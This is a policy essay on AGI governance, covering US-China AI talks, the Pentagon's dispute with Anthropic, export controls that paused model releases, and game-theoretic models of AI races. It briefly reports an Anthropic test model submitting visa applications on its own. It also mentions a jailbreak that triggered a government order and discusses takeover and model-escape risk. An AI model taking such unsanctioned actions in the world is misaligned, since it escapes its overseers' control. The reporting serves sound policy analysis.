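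Adding members also gives spies more places to steal the model from. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that preventing the technology from spreading would be "hard, if not impossible" and that this alone could make the idea unworkable. MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder only a part, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

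Splitting the weights among the nine founders could greatly reduce the risk of theft. Suppose a foreign state has a 10% chance of stealing whatever each founder holds, independently of the others. If all nine had complete copies, the chance of losing the model would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If the thief needed six of the nine parts, the chance would be about 1 in 16,000. But the project has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model, so a spy inside a data centre could steal them without collecting the parts. Splitting the weights also does not protect the researchers' knowledge of how to build another model.

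Excluding China may be the most serious objection to an allied project. A coalition that aims to stay decisively ahead could convince Beijing that it must race harder or find other partners. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in July. MacAskill would invite China to join later and keep Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. Leaving Taiwan out is a drawback, since it makes many of the world's most advanced chips. China would also be joining an organisation in which the US already had a majority.

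MIRI's approach avoids this problem by making China a leading party from the start, but it requires two rivals to inspect each other's data centres.

Enforcement is hardest against the strongest member. MacAskill's draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, so the US could use its 52% of the votes to veto any action against itself. The main protection would then be the kill switches and encrypted weights, which might work if the US tried to seize an unfinished project but would be much less reliable if it already had a superintelligence to help get around them. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement once one member had a decisive advantage. A halt would face the same difficulty if a government secretly reached superintelligence, although the halt would forbid the training run that could produce one.

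### Where talks between the US and China stand

The United States and China are discussing warnings and safeguards, not a joint project or a halt. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's account also included the channel and the talks (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

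Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share. He suggests that one such incident might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. But a government may not want to admit that one of its companies caused the break-in, especially if the report would also reveal what the company's models can do.

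By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue was set up. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could improve safety even if neither side trusted the other, because a better test for a dangerous capability helps whoever uses it. But sharing a test can also reveal what a country's models can do, which may limit how much either side offers.

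Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for cooperation to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that none of the written statements after the meeting included this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

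Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had argued that regulation would help China win, so this is a change in tone. It is still far from a limit on development, and at the same summit he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

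Meanwhile, the race continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The two presidents have another chance to go further in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

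## How far governments are likely to take control

The promises that the American and Chinese presidents can make each other about AI depend on what each can make his country's companies do. In 2026 the US government tested several of its powers over AI companies, and it apparently used two of them in new ways.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would matter too much in a war to be left to companies, and he expects a state project by 2027 or 2028. Others expect soft nationalisation, in which officials add one form of control after another. Forethought argues that centralisation is not inevitable and that people can still influence whether it happens.

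The main argument for expecting soft nationalisation is that full government ownership would be expensive. The Manhattan Project built an industry that hardly existed before, whereas frontier AI already has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it. Some labs are also part of much larger businesses. To take over Google's lab, for example, the government would have to separate it from products that depend on its models. Officials can get much of what they want at lower cost by demanding reports on models and requiring licences to keep them from foreigners, so they would take ownership only as a last resort. Many officials also think the US leads because private companies compete.

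The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Aschenbrenner would count a joint venture or an arrangement with defence contractors as the government project he predicts. They differ mainly on whether the companies will merge their research under one chain of command. Officials have little reason to force a merger if they can get what they want from separate companies, so the outcome depends heavily on what existing law lets them compel companies to do.

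### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a customer, the government can ask for any contract terms, and a supplier can refuse them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing law, according to the US District Court for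 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

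Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

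In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that an under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Government lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach into a model the military was already using. Lin added that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

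The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still use Claude.

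The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are only limited evidence.

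The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic. The boycott by contractors was a far bigger threat. Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department conceded in that case that contractors could keep using Claude for their other customers. That concession makes refusing the Pentagon much less costly for a company than Hegseth first threatened.

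The appeals ruling could still make developers less willing to put limits on their models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send the Pentagon an altered update. The court also cited requests that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could make a similar case against any of them. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

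The Pentagon's supporters also have a reasonable argument. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. It objects to a supplier that takes the work and then reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer who relies on a model in combat needs to know that it will do what he asks. But the Pentagon could have met that need by choosing another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do.

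### Compelling a company to supply its model

Because Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic instead of using the Defense Production Act, no court decided whether the Act could have forced the company to drop its two limits. Deliberately refusing a priority order under the Act is a crime, but the Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier doesn't sell. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms. If the Pentagon had wanted a model retrained to refuse less, Anthropic could have said it didn't sell one. But the outcome would have been uncertain, because the Commerce Department can override these exceptions.

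Officials can also use the Act to collect information. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act can also protect companies from antitrust law when they make government-sponsored agreements. This might allow some of the coordination between labs that Amodei says is legally difficult today.

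Another part of the Act shields companies from liability for harm that results from obeying an order. Suppose the government ordered a company to supply a model without its usual safeguards, and the model then helped someone attack a power grid. The victims might be unable to sue the company, even though it had warned against removing the safeguards, and the government that made the decision would not necessarily have to compensate them either.

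Security clearances give officials control over people, because officials decide who gets and keeps one, and courts rarely overrule them. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, while its limits on Claude were already in place. But a company needs a clearance only for classified work. The President's classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't just declare a private lab's research secret. The law on nuclear weapons is stricter and can make a bomb design secret from the moment anyone writes it down. A secret AGI project would probably need a similar law, or contracts that gave the state control of the research.

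The military can test each Claude model before using it on classified systems, but Anthropic can't read the military's prompts or shut the model down, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California found. The company's two limits were contractual promises that it had no technical way to enforce.

### How an export rule stopped a release

Export controls proved a much faster way to stop a model. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign access to both. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), any foreign person inside or outside the US would need a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

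CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require the company to cut off Americans. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. The government caused the suspension, but the company made it wider than the order required. A company with a huge number of online customers can't easily check all their nationalities overnight, so a ban on foreign access can work as a ban on release.

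Officials gave safety as the reason for the export-control order. They were worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. A partner that CNN identified as Amazon had found one for Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's view. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

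Two weeks later, the government gave some trusted American organisations access to Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Congress has never passed a law requiring AI companies to get such approval.

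Companies have few ways to resist an order like this. They can ask for a licence or negotiate, as Anthropic did, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the court review that usually applies to government agencies. A company could still challenge an order as unconstitutional, but the case might take months. The main limit on the power is that it applies only to foreigners, so a developer that could reliably verify citizenship could keep selling to Americans and could probably keep developing the model with American staff.

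The threat of a shutdown gives developers a strong reason to find jailbreaks before they launch. If a model brings in $5 billion a year, nineteen days offline would cost about $260 million in sales, while the maximum fine for a violation of California's safety law is $1 million. But a company can respond to this incentive only if it knows how much testing is enough. Neither side explained what technical changes had ended the dispute, so other developers learned that the government could stop a release but very little about how to prevent that.

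OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request the same month, but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". CNA reports that Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to the government choosing his customers.

### Shares, investment and emergencies

The federal stakes in AI companies that Trump officials have reportedly discussed would be harder to arrange than the Intel deal. The government paid for most of its Intel stake by converting grants that Congress had already approved for chip makers, and AI companies have no comparable grants. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 10% stake would be worth about $85 billion. Either Congress would have to provide the money or the company would have to give the shares away. Anthropic has been on the stock market since November, so the government could buy its shares there, but Congress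 would have to fund that purchase too.

A stake would also give the state a small financial reason to oppose delays. Suppose three more months of testing would lower a company's value by $20 billion and prevent an expected $5 billion of damage to Americans. A government with no shares would want the testing. One with a 10% stake would lose $2 billion on its shares, but it would still favor the testing if it counted all the damage to its citizens. The stake would change its decision only if the expected damage were below $2 billion. Officials who care more about the share price than the risk could decide differently.

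The government can sometimes use controls on foreign investment to gain a say in a company without buying a stake. The golden share in U.S. Steel, for example, was one of the conditions for getting a Japanese takeover past the federal committee that reviews foreign investments. A lab that wanted foreign money might have to accept similar conditions. A lab with only American investors wouldn't need the committee's approval, so officials wouldn't have this leverage.

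A President facing a sudden AI crisis might try to seize a lab without waiting for Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Lin cited this precedent in the Anthropic case, but she rejected the company's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. Presidents have more freedom to decide what the government buys than to take control of private property.

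The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a later emergency law, lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. He could use it to cut a lab off from foreign investors or customers, but not to run the lab.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027.

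Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, while David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. The final report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

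The group can recommend rules but can't make companies obey them. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group didn't discuss any new laws or regulations at its first meeting. It asked the President's science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Sacks, a critic of Amodei's plan, co-chairs those advisers, so they seem unlikely to give licensing strong support. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complains that the effort lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

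The group's most useful product for safety may be an incident reporting system, which would give officials early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. The first case before the group was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The charter also proposes considering whether the law should require labs to report such incidents. Until the law requires it, reporting depends on companies trusting whoever receives the reports.

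Michael, who is in charge of building this system, also wrote the memo that called Anthropic hostile, partly because of what the company had told the press. A lab might worry that if it reported an embarrassing failure, the Pentagon would later use the report as evidence against it. But hiding a failure is also risky, because the group's leaders have warned that they won't tolerate late reports. A law that limited how officials could use the reports would make it safer for companies to report failures honestly.

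### Which powers have moved

The table lists the main steps since August 2025, with the power that each one moved towards the state and the reason officials gave.

| Step | Power that moved | Was safety the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Intel, August 2025 | Ownership, without board seats | No, the aim was to support American chip making |
| Blacklisting of Anthropic, February–March 2026 | Payment, since the state used its spending to punish a supplier | No, officials feared the company would interfere with military use |
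| Pentagon agreements with OpenAI, Google and others, May 2026 | Payment | No, the agreements were for military technology |
| Voluntary 30-day review, June 2026 | Seeing inside, if the developer agrees | Yes, along with national security |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Deciding on release, for almost three weeks | Yes, because of a jailbreak |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Deciding on release, informally | Yes, along with national security |
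| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Seeing inside, if companies report incidents | Partly |

Officials gained influence mainly over releases. None of these steps gave them a say over what a company trains, although the export order could have disrupted research by keeping foreign staff away from the models. If the greatest danger comes from models that companies use internally to build better ones, officials still have little control over that danger. The steps also did not make the state or a company pay more of the cost when a model harms someone.

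The control over releases is also easy to undo. Trump could stop making requests at any time, and a new President could revoke his orders, just as Trump revoked Biden's. An agency set up by Congress to license models would be harder to abolish.

### What Congress might do after the midterms

Congress could remove most of the legal obstacles to a takeover, and it can act quickly in a crisis. On 30 July 2008, a new law gave a federal regulator stronger powers to take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulator used those powers 38 days later. The government replaced the chief executives and got the right to buy 79.9% of the shares, but the companies stayed in business and other investors kept some shares.

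That case suggests how the government might come to take over an AI company. It acted then because the companies were close to collapse and much of the housing market depended on them. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals, the theft of a model by a foreign state, or a financial crisis at a large AI company might produce similar support for a takeover. Without such a shock, a state project by 2028 looks unlikely, since the government can already delay releases without paying for anything. Tighter control over releases seems much more likely, whichever party is in power.

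The midterms should make Congress more active. The new Congress meets on 3 January, almost six weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's deadline. Democratic committee chairs will then be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies and from the officials who influence their releases. This would let Congress learn what the labs are doing without passing a new law.

Passing binding rules will be harder. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote. If Trump vetoed a bill, 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 senators would have to vote to override him, assuming everyone voted. Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. They might do better by adding AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto, but they would probably have to accept weaker rules.

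Public opinion gives members of both parties a reason to try, but the NBC exit poll doesn't show what voters want Congress to do about AI. Some may want safety inspections, while others may want lower electricity bills or protection for their jobs. Senator Sanders's plan for partial public ownership might appeal to people worried about how wealth is distributed, but it wouldn't by itself require safety tests. Congress could respond to the election by restricting data centres without regulating the models.

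### China's private labs and the state

China's government has increased its control over AI without taking over the country's leading labs. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, said the market should lead AI development, with companies as the main actors. The state would guide them through planning and policy support, and handle security and regulation. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030.

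China's rules on releases are also stricter on paper. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules forbid content that could undermine the government or national unity, and also cover matters such as discrimination and privacy. Much of this is political control, and it would do little to stop a model from escaping its developers. The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A lab can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally, as it can under the informal US rules.

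The Chinese state can influence a company with a very small stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government took a much larger stake in Intel but got no board seat. The Chinese government also limits travel by AI staff, which gives officials influence over people who own no shares.

The United States and China differ most in how easily a company can refuse the government. Anthropic publicly turned down the Pentagon, sued it and won one of its two cases. It kept selling to everyone else while the courts decided. A Chinese lab couldn't expect independent courts to protect it in a similar dispute with the army. If Beijing decided AI had become too dangerous, it could probably stop its labs faster than Washington could, though it could just as easily order them to speed up.

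## Whether one project would race less than several companies

Merging the US AI companies into one project would end most of the race among them. But it might make the race between the US and China more dangerous, because Beijing could order Chinese labs to speed up in response.

### How competition lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; republished in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone. If the winner chose 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

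A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense is more than hostility, because it also depends on how bad a disaster would be:

*e* = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

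A government that values winning at 100, losing at 0 and a disaster at −100 has an enmity of 0.5. If it came to value a disaster at −900, its enmity would fall to 0.1, even though it disliked its rival as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability matters more than taking risks. The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

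| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In these results, more teams and more enmity usually make a disaster more likely. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of *μ* or *e*. Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

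In the model, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when cutting corners would help them win. This weakens the case for AI companies being more open about their progress, although later models reach a different conclusion.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but they assume that every team is equally hostile to every other. An American company probably minds losing to another American company much less than the Chinese government would mind losing to the Pentagon.

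### A merger at home and a rival abroad

The case in which everyone knows everyone's capability is the most useful for thinking about a merger. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*, and a rival trails it in capability by *D*. To win, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below *s − D*, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival gets *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety to win is therefore worthwhile only if

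*s − D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *D/e*.

The leader can choose any safety level up to *D/e* without giving the rival a reason to undercut it. If *D/e* is more than 1, the leader can choose full safety. This agrees with the paper's own result.

The following example uses invented numbers and is not from the paper. It extends the model to rivals with unequal enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues mention only as a possible refinement. The leading American company has a domestic rival close behind and a Chinese rival further back. Each rival limits how safe the company can be, and the company has to stay within the lower limit.

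| Situation | Closest threat | *D* | *e* | Highest safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American companies | Domestic rival | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Merged, and China doesn't react | Chinese rival | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Merged, and China reacts strongly | Chinese rival | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Before the merger, competition with the Chinese rival alone would have allowed a safety level of 0.5, but competition with the domestic rival held it to 0.25. Merging the American companies removes the domestic competition and raises the level to 0.5. But if the merger alarms China so much that it catches up a little and comes to consider an American victory as bad as a disaster, the level falls to 0.2, slightly below the original 0.25.

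A rise in China's enmity alone would not cancel the benefit in this example. If the lead stayed at 0.3 and enmity rose to 1, the safety level would be 0.3, still above 0.25. If enmity stayed at 0.6, the merger would do harm only if the American lead fell below 0.15. The result therefore depends mostly on whether China can speed up and on how much more it would fear a government project than several companies.

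A law could achieve much the same thing without a merger. If it required both American companies to keep safety at 0.5, the domestic rival couldn't legally undercut the leader, and the Chinese rival wouldn't want to. But if the law required 0.8, the Chinese rival could cut its safety to just under 0.5 and win. American developers, merged or not, can't raise safety far without a larger lead or an agreement with China.

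### Would merging increase the lead?

Forethought agrees that combining the companies' chips might produce the larger lead that supporters of a single project want to use to proceed more cautiously. In the example, a lead of 0.5 with enmity of 0.6 would raise the safety level to 0.83.

Several things could shrink the lead instead. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might merge its own labs, and might do so more efficiently. It could also try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories.

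Forethought tentatively guessed that centralising development would intensify the race with China and would not significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It also thought that regulating the race between Western companies seemed fairly feasible, which would leave less of that race for a merger to remove. Two years later, regulation looks less feasible because Congress still hasn't passed binding rules for frontier developers. A merger would therefore now remove a more dangerous domestic race than Forethought expected.

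The guess about China could also be wrong, as Forethought admits. If China can't get enough chips to speed up, a merger could increase the American lead even if China wanted to race. Whether China can get those chips is probably the most important factual question in the argument. American chip controls strengthen the case for a merger if they work, but they may also make China more hostile.

### How a rival that falls behind behaves

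In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead is always safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that this isn't true for every rival. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can use the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that uses it can choose a powerful version or a weaker, safer one.

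A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits, and the danger then rises if it catches up. But a very hostile state that is only a little behind may gamble on an unsafe version because it can't win any other way, and the danger then falls if it catches up. The paper compares this with a footrace, in which the runners most tempted to cut a corner are those slightly too far back to win fairly.

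A merged project that gains only a modest lead might leave China far enough behind to be desperate but close enough to have a chance of catching up. A very large lead could avoid this problem, but the project would have to pass through a modest lead first.

There is some evidence that falling behind encourages recklessness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is weak evidence about governments, because a player in a game can't ask advisers, negotiate or lose a war.

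Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose a weak version of a technology has a 2% risk of disaster and a powerful version has an 8% risk, and a government uses the weak one. If new research halves the risk of the powerful version to 4%, the government might switch to it, which would double the total risk. This effect disappears once the technology is safe enough. Until then, a merged project could spend far more on alignment and still be more dangerous, if its leaders used every improvement as a reason to build something more powerful.

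### Theft, sabotage and war

A rival state can also respond by interfering with the leader. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect interference. Supporters of a race think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps including the ability to disable another country's nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believe this too, they will see an American project as a threat to their country's survival.

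China could then try to steal the technology, which would erase the American lead if it succeeded. If American security prevents theft, China has more reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping the US wouldn't start a nuclear war in return.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the US could avoid this danger, and they find problems with all of them:

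- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then the US would have much less reason to race.
- The US might hide its progress. But a project this large would be visible through its energy use, supply chains and staff.
- China might think it has a good chance of winning. But that requires a close race, which leaves no time for extra caution.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a national project could build a lead and use part of it for testing, because the lead might provoke an attack. A merged project could be especially vulnerable because, as Katzke and Futerman note, extreme centralisation would make it easier to destroy in a single strike.

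However, their argument depends on superintelligence arriving suddenly and being militarily decisive, an assumption they take from supporters of a race. If AI improves military power gradually, other countries have time to adapt, and China has less reason to risk a war. The US would also have less reason to race, which weakens the case for a national project meant mainly to win.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, outlines how the US and China might reach stability and cooperate because each could threaten to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. If both sides expected a sprint to superintelligence to fail, neither would have much reason to start one.

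A single national project would give China a clear target, which would make the threat behind this kind of deterrence more credible. But a false alarm would also be more likely to lead to an attack on something the US considers vital. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that the plan needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which discusses the debate over the plan, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

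### Is racing the best choice if the other side stops?

Whether the US and China could agree to slow down depends partly on what each would do if it trusted the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think both would hold back. They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races.

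With these payoffs, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a small amount of trust would be enough.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, only enforcement could stop the race, however much the two sides trusted each other.

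*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down alone becomes less secure, so both cut alignment work to the minimum. But this measure has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries, which is the main reason to hold back, so it's not surprising that both race in the model.

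*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause to make their systems safe. A simplified version of the model shows how the better choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose two equal states that both pause would each have an even chance of a safe win worth 1, with nothing for the loser. A state that raced alone would win for certain, but with a 15% chance of a catastrophe with harm *C*. Racing would be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and pausing would be worth 0.5, so the harm needs to be only about 2.3 times the value of winning for pausing to be better. If the loser would still get half the benefits, the threshold falls to about 0.7 times.

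In the full model, the outcome also depends on the gap between the states. When the gap is small and neither side fears disaster enough to hold back, both race. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful opponent. A merger that increased the American lead could move the world from the first situation to the second, where American developers would be more careful but the most reckless project might be Chinese.

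The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its argument that fear of disaster can make restraint rational is sound, but leaders in Washington and Beijing may not be afraid enough for it to apply. The 15% figure comes from expert surveys whose results differ widely.

### Could several companies slow down together?

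A merger is less necessary if companies can pace themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

The outcome depends on how that risk compares with the rewards for speed. Suppose both companies' profits would grow 10 percentage points a year faster if both raced than if both moved at the speed of safety research. Suppose also that a company would gain 20 points by racing if its rival's progress stayed the same.

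- If the yearly risk from racing is below 10%, the companies can't sustain a joint slowdown, because either would gain by racing.
- If it is between 10% and 20%, racing together and slowing down together are both stable. Each company does what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above 20%, slowing down together is stable and permanent racing is not.

Outside help could matter most in the middle range. There, both companies would prefer the slower pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. An agreement, a law or a trusted inspector could move both companies to the safer outcome without merging them.

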